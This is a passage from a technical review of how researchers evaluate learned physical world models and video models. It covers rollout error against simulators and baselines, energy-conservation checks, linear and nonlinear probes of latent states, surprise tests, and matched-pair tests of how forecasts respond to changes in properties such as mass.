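Researchers can separate the two sources of error by running an exact simulator from the model's estimate of the starting state. Suppose the real system multiplies differences by 1.1 per step, and the estimate is off by 0.001. After 50 steps, the exact simulator is off by 0.001 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about 0.12. If the model is also off by 0.12, the starting error can explain all of it. If the model is off by 1.2, its prediction is at least 1.08 away from the simulator's, and the dynamics model is responsible for that difference.

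Testers often don't know the exact starting error, so they run the simulator many times. *Motion Without State* (2026) tests video models on a ball that rolls along drawn tracks and ramps. For each scene, it runs 64 simulations that vary whatever the first frame doesn't determine, and uses the spread of their results as a tolerance band. It also continues the simulation from the state the video model has reached, which tests later motion without penalising earlier mistakes.

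A model's errors can also grow too slowly. In the atmosphere, tiny differences in the starting state should grow quickly, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) reports that in two physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. None of the AI weather models it tested reproduced this growth, although they forecast accurately and responded normally to larger differences. A test that rewarded only slow error growth would have favoured the AI models for behaviour that appears to be physically wrong.

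### What should a rollout beat?

The simplest baseline assumes that nothing changes. *ThinkJEPA* (2026) includes one that repeats the last observed latent state for the whole rollout, as a sanity check. In *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested V-JEPA 2's action-conditioned predictor using actions that do nothing, and its predictions were no better than repeating the final frame. The predictor had trained on robot video and was tested on synthetic scenes, so the unfamiliar setting may explain part of the failure.

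The no-change baseline is too easy to beat for a moving object. If a puck glides at 1 m/s without friction, the no-change forecast is off by 1 m after one second, but a forecast that the puck keeps its speed is exactly right. A model that matches the constant-speed forecast need not have learned anything about forces. A steady 2 N push on a 2 kg puck at rest is a better test, because both forecasts are off by half a metre after one second.

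In Singh's audit, a forecast that a walking robot would keep its last measured velocity predicted its position after two seconds better than either learned model did. The robot walked about 1.5 m in that time. The constant-velocity forecast was off by 0.45 m, the model trained on its own rollouts by 0.51 m, and the model trained on true states by 0.84 m. The model trained on its own rollouts beat the constant-velocity forecast only over longer periods, such as 7.4 seconds. By step 29, a little over half a second in, the model trained on true states already had a larger overall error than a forecast of no change.

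Measuring a model's advantage over a baseline on longer predictions can also show damage that a one-step test misses. Singh set the smallest 30% of a model's weights to zero. The pruned model kept 90% of the original's advantage over the no-change forecast when predicting one step ahead, but only 39% when predicting two seconds ahead.

### One physical effect at a time

When a rollout fails in a complicated scene, it is hard to tell which physical rule the model got wrong. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ten simulated tasks that each isolate one kind of motion. Five involve mostly straight-line or curved movement, such as free fall, projectiles and a simple pendulum. Three involve rotation, and two, an elastic collision and a bouncing ball, depend on the conservation of energy. The tasks have no reward. The models receive the full physical state and the forces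 applied at each step, so their errors cannot come from missing information.

Li, Xia and colleagues trained four types of model on randomly collected episodes. Each model received ten true steps and then predicted 90 more. The table shows each model's mean squared error on four of the tasks. The scales differ between tasks, so errors can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Spin | Roll | Circular motion | Rotation |
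|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model from DreamerV3 | 341.6 | 0.026 | 0.823 | 0.084 |
| Transformer | 64.08 | 0.014 | 0.978 | 0.023 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 2.32 | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0012 |
| MoSim | 0.632 | 0.0035 | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 |

MoSim learns how fast the state changes and calculates the motion from that, and its developers specify which inputs are positions and which are velocities. These design choices probably explain much of its advantage on rigid-body motion. On Atari games, where changes are abrupt, it did worst of the four models. On some tasks its error was low at first but grew exponentially as the prediction horizon increased. The other models' errors changed less with the horizon, so a ranking made at one horizon may not hold at another.

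On the spin task, the error fell as the rollout went on. Li, Xia and colleagues think the object came to rest, which made later steps easy to predict. A low error late in a rollout may therefore show only that the motion has stopped. Their results table doesn't include a baseline that predicts no change, which would help to identify such cases.

### Chains of collisions

When one ball hits a second and the second hits a third, an error in predicting the first collision affects all the later ones. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) studied such chains with five identical balls that bounce in a box without losing energy. The control videos were equally long but showed a single ball in the same box. That ball's position at any time can be calculated directly from its starting position and velocity.

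They compared two ways of generating video. Standard video diffusion models start from noise and refine all the frames together over many denoising steps. The alternative generates a few frames at a time, with each group building on the previous one.

They also measured error in two ways. *Global error* is the distance between the generated balls and their true positions. For *local error*, they took the balls' positions and speeds from the generated video five frames earlier, ran the exact simulator forward from there and compared the result with the generated frame. Local error tests whether the model still follows the collision rules after its earlier mistakes have moved the balls off their true paths. The table gives results for models with 217 million parameters, for videos of 25 and 49 frames.

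| Balls and method | Global, 25 | Global, 49 | Local, 25 | Local, 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, all frames together | 1.44 | 2.92 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| Five, frames in order | 1.18 | 2.80 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| One, all frames together | 0.31 | 1.42 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| One, frames in order | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

With five balls and 49 frames, the two methods have almost the same global error, because collisions magnify any mistake and both predictions end up far from the truth. Their local errors still differ clearly. With one ball, the local errors are close and hardly change with video length, so length alone does not explain the five-ball difference. The single-ball global error is still lower when frames are generated in order.

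Diaz Chao and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortage of *serial computation*, meaning steps that must run one after another. To predict the fifth collision, a model has to work out the previous four. More denoising steps did not help. For a larger model on 49-frame videos, the local error was 0.88 with 50 steps and 0.92 with 200. A deeper network helped more than a wider one. A model with 30 layers and 217 million parameters had a local error of 1.06, compared with 1.23 for one with 10 wider layers and 301 million parameters.

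They also give a theoretical reason. If the opening frames determine the future, a network that denoises perfectly can recover that future in a single pass, so repeating the pass adds no further reasoning. The proof assumes deterministic motion and a nearly perfect network. Its conclusion that a fixed-depth network cannot handle ever longer chains also depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about computation.

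If this explanation is right, a model that fails on a long chain may still have the rule for a single collision but be unable to apply it enough times in a row. The local error on short chains is better evidence of whether the model has the rule.

### Checks that need no reference trajectory

Even without a recording or simulator to compare with, a tester can check whether a rollout obeys relations that hold for any correct trajectory. For example, the total energy and momentum of a group of objects should stay constant when there is no friction or outside force. *Energy drift* is the change in total energy since the start, divided by the starting energy.

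Wang, Wei and colleagues used energy drift to test models of three bodies that attract one another by gravity. A drift of 1 means the energy has changed by 100%. The models learned to predict single steps from exact positions and momenta. They then ran for 2,000 steps, a hundred times their training horizon.

| Model | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 2.6 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
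| Plain network, strong penalty for energy errors | 0.011 | 0.33 | 115 to over 10,000 |
| Learned rates of change, integrated over time | 0.08 | 300 to 4,000 | over 10,000 |
| Built-in conservation of a learned energy | 0.40 | 2.7 | 7.1 |

The penalised network looks best at 100 steps, but by 2,000 steps it has broken down, and only the model with built-in conservation still makes bounded predictions. The penalty kept the network's energy correct near the training data but did not give it a rule that holds indefinitely.

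Other checks compare parts of the model's output with each other. Singh tested whether the predicted joint angles changed as fast as the predicted joint speeds implied. Across 97 simulators, the mismatch had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the error at 100 steps, while one-step error had a correlation of 0.32 with it. The correlation for the mismatch fell to 0.83 when a walking policy chose the commands. The check failed to detect when an individual rollout had gone wrong. Forcing the angles to match the speeds more than doubled the long-range error, because the relation is only approximate at 50 steps a second.

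### Why passing a conservation check is not enough

Suppose a 1 kg puck moving at 2 m/s hits an identical puck at rest, head-on and without losing energy. The first puck should stop and the second should leave at 2 m/s. If a model instead lets the first puck pass through the second, the total momentum is still 2 kg·m/s and the kinetic energy is still 2 joules. The rollout passes both conservation checks even though the model missed the collision. Diaz Chao and colleagues saw generated balls pass through each other in this way.

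A model can also conserve the wrong energy. The last model in Wang, Wei and colleagues' table uses a *symplectic* update, which calculates each step so that a quantity close to the model's learned energy is nearly conserved. The learned energy can differ from the true one, and after 2,000 steps the true energy was off by 710%. When the researchers made gravity repel instead of attract, this model's predictions stayed closer to the old attractive motion.

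Wang, Wei and colleagues built in another rule, which made the force proportional to a number for the strength of gravity, so changing the number's sign reversed the force. A model with this rule but without built-in conservation correctly predicted motion under repulsive gravity without ever training on it, but its energy drift still exceeded 10,000. A model with both rules passed both tests. These results show what each rule contributes, but they are not evidence that a network would discover the rules, because the researchers supplied them.

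A wrong built-in rule can be hard to notice. When the true force depended on the square of the gravity number, a model whose built-in rule made force proportional to that number still fitted the training conditions well. But it wrongly predicted that the force would reverse when the number became negative.

For the same reason, a conservation score is weaker evidence of learning when conservation is part of the model's design. *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models* (2026) reports energy drift for a model built around a conserved energy. The paper's separate measurements of position, speed and acceleration are better evidence that the model follows the right path.

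Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained DreamerV3's world model, which has no built-in conservation law, on video of a frictionless pendulum and searched its latent states for a quantity that stayed constant along each trajectory. The search found one in all three trained models, and its correlation with the true energy was about 0.97. The quantity stayed nearly constant while the models received real frames but drifted in rollouts. Adjusting the latent state at each step to bring the quantity back towards its original value reduced the 50-step error by 2.9% to 3.5%, while random corrections of the same kind usually made the error much worse. In one of the three models, a few random corrections worked better than the real one. The evidence comes from one simple system, but it suggests that a model can learn a physical constraint from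 video and then violate it in its own rollouts.

Many real systems lose energy. A 2 kg puck sliding at 1 m/s on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.1 stops after about a second, and its kinetic energy falls from 1 joule to zero. A model that conserves energy would predict that it slides forever. When Wang, Wei and colleagues added drag, a model designed to conserve energy could not reproduce the loss, and one designed to allow for losses lost energy at roughly half the true rate. Bao's search correctly found no conserved quantity in models trained on a damped pendulum. An energy check is therefore useful only if the tester knows how much energy the system should lose.

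### Consistent predictions about the wrong object

Developers also check whether several rollouts agree. *IMPLY* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) shows that a model can pass this test even if its predictions don't depend on the object in the scene. In the paper's simulated scene, a puck hits a box of unknown mass and friction, and the box slides. The world model predicts the slide for five different puck speeds. The paper then uses a simulator to find the single mass and friction that best fit all five predictions. The remaining mismatch is the model's *self-disagreement*.

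Mehta and Baviskar tested this self-disagreement score on stand-in models with deliberate faults. One predicted the typical slide for each speed, whichever box was pushed. It scored 0.006, close to an exact simulator's 0.005, because one typical box explains all its predictions. They then required the same mass and friction to also explain two real pushes of the actual box. The mismatch rose to 0.165 for the faulty model but only to 0.006 for the exact simulator.

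The same problem appeared in V-JEPA 2-AC after fine-tuning on this scene. When the model received video of two pushes of the correct box, its predicted slides had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones across 300 boxes, compared with 0.05 when the video showed a different box. Self-disagreement was lower with the correct video for only 52% of boxes, about chance. The version of self-disagreement tied to real pushes was lower with the correct video for 73% of boxes, and its correlation with the actual prediction error was at least 0.92.

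The method needs an accurate simulator of the scene and a chance to push the object beforehand. The score also requires predictions that respond to the action. When Mehta and Baviskar adapted the video model Cosmos-Predict2 to the same scene, its videos looked faithful, but the box slid 26 mm at every puck speed. The true distance ranged from 26 to 159 mm, so they left the model out of the scoring.

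## What can be read from a model's internal states?

A model may predict badly even though its latent states encode the right physical quantities, or predict well without encoding them, so researchers also examine the latent states directly. They usually do this with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a quantity such as velocity from another model's frozen latent states. A good probe score shows that the states contain enough information to recover the quantity, but not that the model computed it or that the model's predictions depend on it.

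### A probe, step by step

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) probed three video generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They used a simulator to render 200 videos of each of three scenes: a rolling ball, colliding balls and a thrown ball. The simulator also gave them the true speed, direction, momentum and strength of gravity for each video.

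1. They froze the generator, so that nothing in it could adapt to the test.
2. They fed it each video with some noise added and saved the numbers that its layers produced, called *activations*. These play the part of latent states. They averaged the activations over a small region around the ball.
3. They fitted a linear probe, ŷ = w·z + b, where z is the averaged activation and ŷ the estimate of, say, speed. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖².
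4. They fitted the probe on four fifths of the videos and tested it on the rest, rotating until every video had served as a test. The split has to separate whole videos. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a probe tested on frame 12 after training on frames 11 and 13 could simply remember the answer.
5. They repeated everything with the targets shuffled between videos. The average R² fell to −0.056, so the probe could not score well by chance.

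The shuffling matters because a latent state may have more numbers than there are videos. A linear probe with 1,500 weights can perfectly fit any set of targets for 200 training videos, including random ones.

A further control is to run the same probe on the model's input. Suppose a latent state lists only a puck's position now and a tenth of a second ago. A probe with weights 10 and −10 reads the speed exactly, although the model has only copied two positions. Kneifl and colleagues therefore probed the noisy input as well. At the heaviest noise, probes on the input scored at chance for every quantity, but probes on the activations of Wan and CogVideoX could already read speed and direction. For gravity, even a single compressed frame of the clean input gave an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.41 to 0.81 from the activations at the same frame. Estimating gravity takes several frames,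 so the generators must have combined information across time. However, they received the whole noisy clip, so they could estimate gravity from a fall already in the input, which does not require predicting one.

An untrained network is another control, because layers with random weights still pass on much of what is in the image. In *CALIPER*, Mehta and Baviskar (2026) read the mass of a sliding box from several frozen networks in a plain simulated scene. The R² was 0.762 for an untrained network and 0.757 for DINOv2, a widely used pretrained image encoder. Without that comparison, DINOv2's score would look like evidence that it had learned something about mass.

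### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent state, so a high score means that the quantity can be read from the state with little further computation. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can find information encoded in more complicated ways, but it can also do physics calculations of its own. If a latent state holds a puck's mass and velocity in separate numbers, the probe can learn to multiply them and report the momentum, though the model never calculated it. A large enough probe trained on raw video would itself be a physics model.

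A linear probe can score well on a quantity that the model does not represent. Suppose pucks weigh 0.5 or 2 kg and move at 1 or 3 m/s, with all four combinations equally common. The best linear formula in mass and velocity predicts momentum with an R² of 0.87, because momentum tends to rise with both. A probe score of 0.87 for momentum therefore does not show that the model represents momentum.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared probes of increasing power on the same frozen models, using two tests. The first was 4,943 pairs of similar videos from the Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) benchmark. One video in each pair is physically plausible and the other isn't, and a pair counts as correct only if the probe classifies both videos correctly. The second was IntPhys 2, where a scene counts as correct only if both possible clips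 get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random ordering would achieve that in one scene out of six.

V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, learned to predict the latent representations of hidden parts of a video, while VideoMAE learned to reconstruct the pixels of hidden parts. LTX-Video is a video generator. The attentive probe is the most powerful because it receives all the activations instead of their average and can relate one moment to another.

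| Model | MVP, linear | MVP, small network | MVP, attentive | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 64.7% |
| VideoMAE | 35.8% | 64.7% | 91.9% | 31.4% | 73.9% |
| LTX-Video | 50.2% | 68.6% | 83.0% | 49.7% | 48.4% |

On MVP, the choice of probe changes V-JEPA's score by almost 50 points and changes which model ranks first. To check that the attentive probe was not memorising, Punzo and colleagues retrained it with the labels shuffled within each pair. V-JEPA's score fell from 95% to 10%. About half the individual videos were still classified correctly, so the probe gave both videos in a pair the same answer about 80% of the time. This rules out memorisation but does not show how much of the reasoning happened in the probe, because a probe that computed plausibility itself would also need correct training labels.

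Repeating a single frame for the length of the clip lowered the score of V-JEPA's attentive probe on MVP by 84 points, so the signal depends on more than one frame. On IntPhys 2, shuffling the frames did not change the results of two of the probes on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version, so the signal those probes used did not depend on the order of events.

### The surprise test

A *surprise test* avoids the problem of the clever probe because it trains nothing. Developmental psychologists show infants a possible and an impossible event and measure which one they look at for longer. For a model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA receives the first frames of a clip and predicts the latent representation of the next ones. The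 encoder then processes the real frames, and the distance between the two is the surprise at that moment:

surprise(t) = ‖ predicted latent(t) − encoded latent(t) ‖.

The procedure measures surprise at successive points in a clip and averages the values. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen in two clips, reappearing on the far side in the first but never in the second. If the average surprise is 0.40 for the first clip and 0.46 for the second, the model passes that pair. The clips are otherwise identical, so a difference in scenery can't explain the result.

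V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on each. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models of the time, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the researchers tested these models by showing them both videos and asking which was impossible.

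Scores varied a lot between physical principles. Garrido and colleagues compared five smaller V-JEPA models with 20 untrained ones. On IntPhys, the trained models scored 85.7% for object permanence (objects continue to exist when hidden) and the untrained ones 51.4%. On GRASP, the trained models scored 98.1% for whether an object has enough support, but the untrained ones scored 58.4%, which suggests that some clips can be told apart without physics. Training brought no significant gain for collisions or solidity. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the low frame rate is the main cause, and that collisions may also be rare in the training videos. The figures show the best achievable performance, because they chose the number of context frames that gave each model its best score on each property.

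The test uses the model's own predictions, so a pass is evidence that the model's expectations reflect the principle, not just that the information is somewhere inside it. But the expectation can be very coarse. A model can pass the permanence test by expecting only that objects don't vanish, without being able to predict how fast a 2 kg puck accelerates. A failure is harder to interpret. A collapsed encoder would show no surprise at anything. The second version of VideoMAE also failed the surprise test, yet Punzo and colleagues' attentive probe could read plausibility from both versions in about 90% of the MVP pairs, so the information was present but the model's pixel error did not reflect it.

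### Do video generators hold more physics than V-JEPA?

Garrido and colleagues interpreted their results as support for predicting in latent space instead of in pixels. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, reported results that seem to contradict this. They ran each video generator's denoising steps backwards, from a real video to noise, and recorded the activations along the way. They trained linear probes on these activations to classify single clips from IntPhys and InfLevel as possible or impossible. Averaged over both benchmarks, the probes were right 81.27% of the time on WAN-1.3B, a small generator, and 71.36% of the time on a V-JEPA 2 encoder. Two other generators, including LTX-Video, also beat every V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE encoder in the comparison.

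Probes on the generators' input, a compressed version of the video, scored 50%, which is chance, so the higher scores on the generators' internal states did not come from the input. Probe accuracy also depended on following the reverse path closely. With 20 backward steps instead of 100, the video could still be reconstructed with only mild loss, but accuracy on WAN-1.3B fell from 82% to 57%.

Punzo and colleagues' results agree with Esmati and colleagues' more than the two studies' headline findings suggest. Using linear probes, as Esmati and colleagues did, Punzo and colleagues found that LTX-Video scored slightly higher than V-JEPA. With an attentive probe, LTX-Video had the lowest score on both benchmarks. Plausibility therefore seems about as easy to read from a generator as from V-JEPA with a simple probe, while a powerful probe extracts more from V-JEPA.

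Averaging may also explain part of the lead that Esmati and colleagues found, because their headline figures are means over all the layers of a network. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed V-JEPA 2 layer by layer on IntPhys and found accuracy near chance for roughly the first third of the network, then a sharp rise to 85–95%. A network at 50% for a third of its layers and 85% for the rest would average 73%, well below the accuracy of its best layers.

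On the harder IntPhys 2 scenes, which have moving cameras and more occlusion, Esmati and colleagues found no clear winner, with every model scoring between about 55% and 68%. The evidence doesn't support ranking generators above V-JEPA in general, or the reverse.

Besides plausibility, which is a yes-or-no judgement, Esmati and colleagues probed for numerical quantities, using videos from the simulator that Kang and colleagues built for their tests on falling and colliding balls. The probes predicted a thrown ball's initial position with an R² of at least 0.99 in every generator, and its initial velocity with an R² of 0.88 in WAN-1.3B and at least 0.99 in the other two. Kang and colleagues' own generators, trained on such clips, could not continue a ball's motion at unfamiliar speeds. These findings are compatible because a model can encode a ball's speed in a video it is given and still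 fail to maintain that speed in the frames it generates.

### New backgrounds, shapes and viewpoints

A probe can also rely on shortcuts. If it learns to read speed from how the ball blurs a particular wooden floor, it will fail on other floors. Kneifl and colleagues tested for this by fitting probes on one version of a scene and applying them to another. They replaced the wooden floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a soda can, or the overhead camera with an oblique one. In the collision scene, they raised the number of balls from two to five.

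They kept the probe's weights but used ten videos from the new scene to fit a scale and an offset. This adjustment is needed because a probe that reads speed in the image will be wrong by a factor of two if the camera moves twice as far away, even though it is still reading the right thing. The test therefore shows whether the same combination of activations still tracks the quantity, but not whether the probe would give the right value in a new scene without this adjustment.

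| Generator | Median R², original scene | Median R², changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.981 | 0.876 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.842 | 0.295 |

Changes in viewpoint reduced transfer the most, and changes in the shape or number of objects reduced it the least. Directions transferred best, while radius and momentum, which depend on the ball's apparent size, transferred worst.

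Probes that read only the region around the ball, which covers 1% to 2% of the activations, scored much better than probes that read an average over the whole frame. When the scene changed, the whole-frame probes had a median R² of 0.77 with the can, but only 0.03 with the new floor and 0.10 with the new viewpoint. The local probes need the ball's position, which the simulator supplied. On real video, researchers would have to track the object first.

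On the original scenes, Open-Sora 2.0 matched the other generators on five of six quantities once the noise was low enough. Only tests on the changed scenes showed that the quantities readable from its internal states were tied to one setting.

### Why clean scenes cannot rank models

Probing studies usually use plain scenes with a fixed camera because the true answer is easy to know. *CALIPER* shows that such scenes can also make every model look equally good. In each of its 2,000 simulated episodes, the model sees two clips of a puck striking a box of unknown mass and friction, each showing the full slide, and a third that stops at the moment of contact. A linear readout on the model's frozen features must then predict how far the box will slide. As a control, Mehta and Baviskar replaced the first two clips with clips of a different box.

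The comparison covered eight representations, including raw pixels, the differences between successive frames, and an untrained network. Each was tested in a clean scene and in a varied scene, where the camera position, lighting, floor colour and two distracting objects changed from clip to clip. The last column gives the typical miss when the readout was used to choose a push speed to slide the box a given distance in the varied scene.

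| Representation | R², clean scene | R², varied scene | Miss, varied scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 4.0 mm |
| Frame differences | 0.996 | 0.944 | 5.7 mm |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 7.1 mm |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 8.5 mm |
| VC-1 | 0.985 | 0.712 | 13.2 mm |
| R3M | 0.990 | 0.703 | 12.7 mm |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 | 13.5 mm |
| Untrained network | 0.977 | 0.476 | 19.6 mm |
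| Push speed only | 0.524 | 0.514 | 19.0 mm |

In the clean scene, the best and worst representations differ by 0.02, and raw pixels do as well as V-JEPA 2. With a fixed camera, the distance the box slid corresponds to a fixed pattern of pixels, so a linear readout can recover it from almost any representation that preserves the image. In the varied scene, a change of camera also moves the box in the image, so a useful representation has to separate the camera's effect from the box's sliding. The untrained network can't do this and does no better than a readout that ignores the box. Swapping in another box's clips removed the gain in both scenes, which confirms that the successful readouts were using the right box's history.

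The ranking in the varied scene is specific to boxes, single impacts and simulated images. The camera in that scene also had a wider view, which made the box look smaller, and Mehta and Baviskar can't say which change caused which loss. Two of the simplest representations, frame differences and raw pixels, still beat three pretrained encoders that process one frame at a time (VC-1, R3M and DINOv2).

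They recommend that a benchmark report the scores of raw pixels and an untrained network next to the best model's, and that its designers check that each change to the physics alters the outcome. They audited their own earlier benchmark and found that in 13 of its 20 combinations of task and property, changing the property had no measurable effect on the simulated result. In one task, for example, the object was falling, so changing its mass or friction made no difference, and a model that ignored those changes would have been right.

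### Readable does not mean used

A probe can pass all these controls even if the model's predictions don't depend on the quantity it decodes. Researchers test for this dependence by changing the activations and checking whether the predictions change.

One method is to erase a quantity from the latent state and measure the effect on prediction. Mehta and Baviskar found the direction that a mass probe relied on, removed it, and repeated this until no linear probe could read the mass. They then refitted the readout that predicts the slide. For raw pixels, mass was almost perfectly readable in the clean scene (R² of 0.983), but erasing it reduced the prediction score by only 0.001. In the varied scene, the same procedure reduced the score by 0.350. The pixels in the clean scene encode the box's position redundantly, so the readout could do without the erased directions. These results come from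 a readout that the researchers fitted, so they don't show what V-JEPA 2's own predictor depends on.

Another method is to change a model's activations and see how the generated video changes. Kneifl and colleagues chose random starting points from which a generator made a ball roll left, then shifted the activations in the direction their probe associated with rolling right. In all three generators, this reversed the ball more often than a text prompt asking for it to roll right, which worked in 30% of cases for Wan 2.1 and in 4% or fewer for the others. Shifting the activations towards "left" never reversed the ball. This is good evidence that the generators use their representation of the ball's direction, but Kneifl and colleagues could not steer other quantities this way.

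Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer of a generator at a time and used their probe to score how implausible the resulting video looked. In WAN-1.3B, noise had the greatest effect in the first nine of the 30 layers, while plausibility was easiest to read at layer 22. This shows that the most readable layer need not be the most influential one. It doesn't show that the early layers encode the physics, because noise in an early layer affects every layer after it.

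Joseph and colleagues asked whether V-JEPA 2 reuses one set of physical variables for different purposes, as a physics engine does. Probes could read speed from the first layers, but they could read the direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the network, the same depth at which physical plausibility became readable. If the model used its estimate of direction to judge plausibility, the probes for the two should rely on similar parts of the latent state. Their overlap was 7% to 13%, no more than for random directions in the latent space. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model has separate representations for separate tasks instead of a compact physical state.

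That conclusion may be too strong. A clip in IntPhys is impossible because an object vanishes, changes shape or suddenly reverses, not because it moves left. Even a physics engine that tracked direction perfectly would store "something impossible happened" separately from "moving left", so we would expect low overlap either way. The other finding is harder to dismiss. Blocking the network's attention to nearby moments in the layers where both abilities appear reduced the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.83 and accuracy on IntPhys from 78% to 52%, about chance. Recognition of objects in still images got only slightly worse. The two abilities therefore depend on some of the same processing, whether or not they share variables.

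A successful probe with good controls therefore supports only the claim that the model's states carry the quantity, in a form that a probe of that power can read, across the scenes tested. Showing that the model uses the quantity requires an intervention, and the next section describes a model whose forecasts ignore a parameter that a probe can read. Reading quantities from the states also does not show that the model has learned the law relating them. Kneifl and colleagues point out that their probes show speed and gravity are present, not that the generator relates them correctly.

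### When a probe finds nothing

A probe may fail because the model doesn't represent the quantity, or because the input doesn't reveal it, as with the mass of a puck at rest. The probe may be too weak, as the linear probes were on MVP, or it may be reading the wrong layer. The result also depends on how researchers prepare the activations. When Mehta and Baviskar probed an untrained network for friction, R² was 0.361 with the activations averaged over all frames and 0.672 with the frames kept separate.

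*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that most of these explanations don't fit. The study trained LeWorldModel, which learns only by predicting its next latent state, on videos of a robot arm moving cubes. It then probed the model with a linear probe and a small neural network, and measured the correlation between true and predicted values on unseen episodes. The gripper's opening was easy to read, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.96, but its rotation angle was almost unreadable, with a correlation of at most 0.11. DINOv2, trained on a vast collection of images, reached about 0.5 for the same angle.

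They then trained a version called PSG-JEPA with the same encoder and predictor but two extra training targets. Small added networks had to predict the robot's measured position and joint angles from each latent state, and to predict from each pair of states how far the joints had moved between them. They discarded the added networks after training. The correlation for the gripper's angle rose to 0.94 with the linear probe and 0.98 with the small-network probe.

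PSG-JEPA scores high with the same images and architecture as LeWorldModel, so the angle must be visible in the images and the encoder must have room for it. LeWorldModel's training did not lead it to keep the angle in a readable form. A more powerful probe might still find traces of the angle, but a planner working from these latent states would face the same difficulty as the probes. PSG-JEPA's high score is not evidence that a model can discover orientation by prediction, because the researchers supplied orientation as a target.

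A failed probe is most convincing as evidence that a model does not represent a quantity when the same probe succeeds on a comparable model given the same input. Without that comparison, the failure shows only that this probe could not read the quantity from these activations.

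## Does the forecast respond correctly when one physical property changes?

A probe can show that a model's latent states encode a puck's mass, but planning requires forecasts that change with the mass by the right amount. Researchers test this with *matched pairs*, two scenes with the same starting state and actions that differ in one physical property. They compare the change in the forecast between the two scenes with the change in the true outcome. Colour, starting position and camera angle can't explain the difference because they are the same in both scenes.

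### Two measures of the response

Suppose a 2 kg puck and a 0.5 kg puck look identical, and earlier pushes have shown the model which is which. Each starts at rest on an air table and gets a 2 N push for one second. In that second, the heavy puck moves 0.5 m and the light one 2 m, a difference of 1.5 m. If the model predicts 1.1 m and 1.4 m, its forecasts differ by only 0.3 m. Dividing 0.3 by 1.5 gives a *slope ratio* of 0.2. The ratio is 1 when the forecast changes as much as the true distance, 0 when it doesn't change, and negative when it changes in the wrong direction.

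With many parameter values, researchers fit a line instead. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, define the slope ratio as

S = β(ŷ | θ) / β(y | θ),

where θ is the parameter, β(ŷ | θ) is the slope of the predicted outcome against it, and β(y | θ) is the slope of the true outcome. Both fits control for the starting state and the other parameters.

A planner also has to compare actions. Let Δy be the true difference in outcome between two action sequences from the same state, such as pushing and not pushing, and Δŷ the predicted difference. The *action-effect error* is

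E = Σ(Δŷ − Δy)² / Σ(Δy)².

The error is 0 for exact predictions and 1 for a model that predicts no effect. Without a push the pucks stay still, so the true effects are 0.5 m and 2 m. The model above therefore has an error of (0.6² + 0.6²)/(0.5² + 2²), or 0.17. The table compares it with other possible models.

| Forecast | 2 kg puck | 0.5 kg puck | Slope ratio | Action-effect error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
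| Correct | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0.3 m short | 0.2 m | 1.7 m | 1 | 0.04 |
| Responds weakly to mass | 1.1 m | 1.4 m | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Ignores mass | 1.25 m | 1.25 m | 0 | 0.26 |
| Heavy puck goes farther | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | −0.33 | 0.47 |
| No movement | 0 m | 0 m | 0 | 1 |

Researchers need both the slope ratio and the error, because a model with a perfect slope ratio can still be off by a constant amount, and a model that ignores mass can still have a fairly low error.

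In a scene with several events, the forecast should also change only where the property matters. If a puck knocks over a row of blocks while a ball rolls past on the other side of the table, making the puck heavier should change how the blocks fall but not the ball's path. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) tests video models for this by comparing a pair of generated videos with a pair of reference videos.

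### What the model has to observe first

A slope ratio of 0 counts against a model only if the parameter could be inferred from the model's input. As with the repainted pucks, a test of mass has to include an earlier push or collision in the input, because a freely gliding puck on an air table moves the same way whatever its mass.

Mehta and Baviskar's box-sliding test, described earlier, shows how important this evidence is. Without the two earlier strikes on the same box, a readout from V-JEPA 2 had an R² of 0.495 in the plain scene, no better than a readout given only the speed of the final strike.

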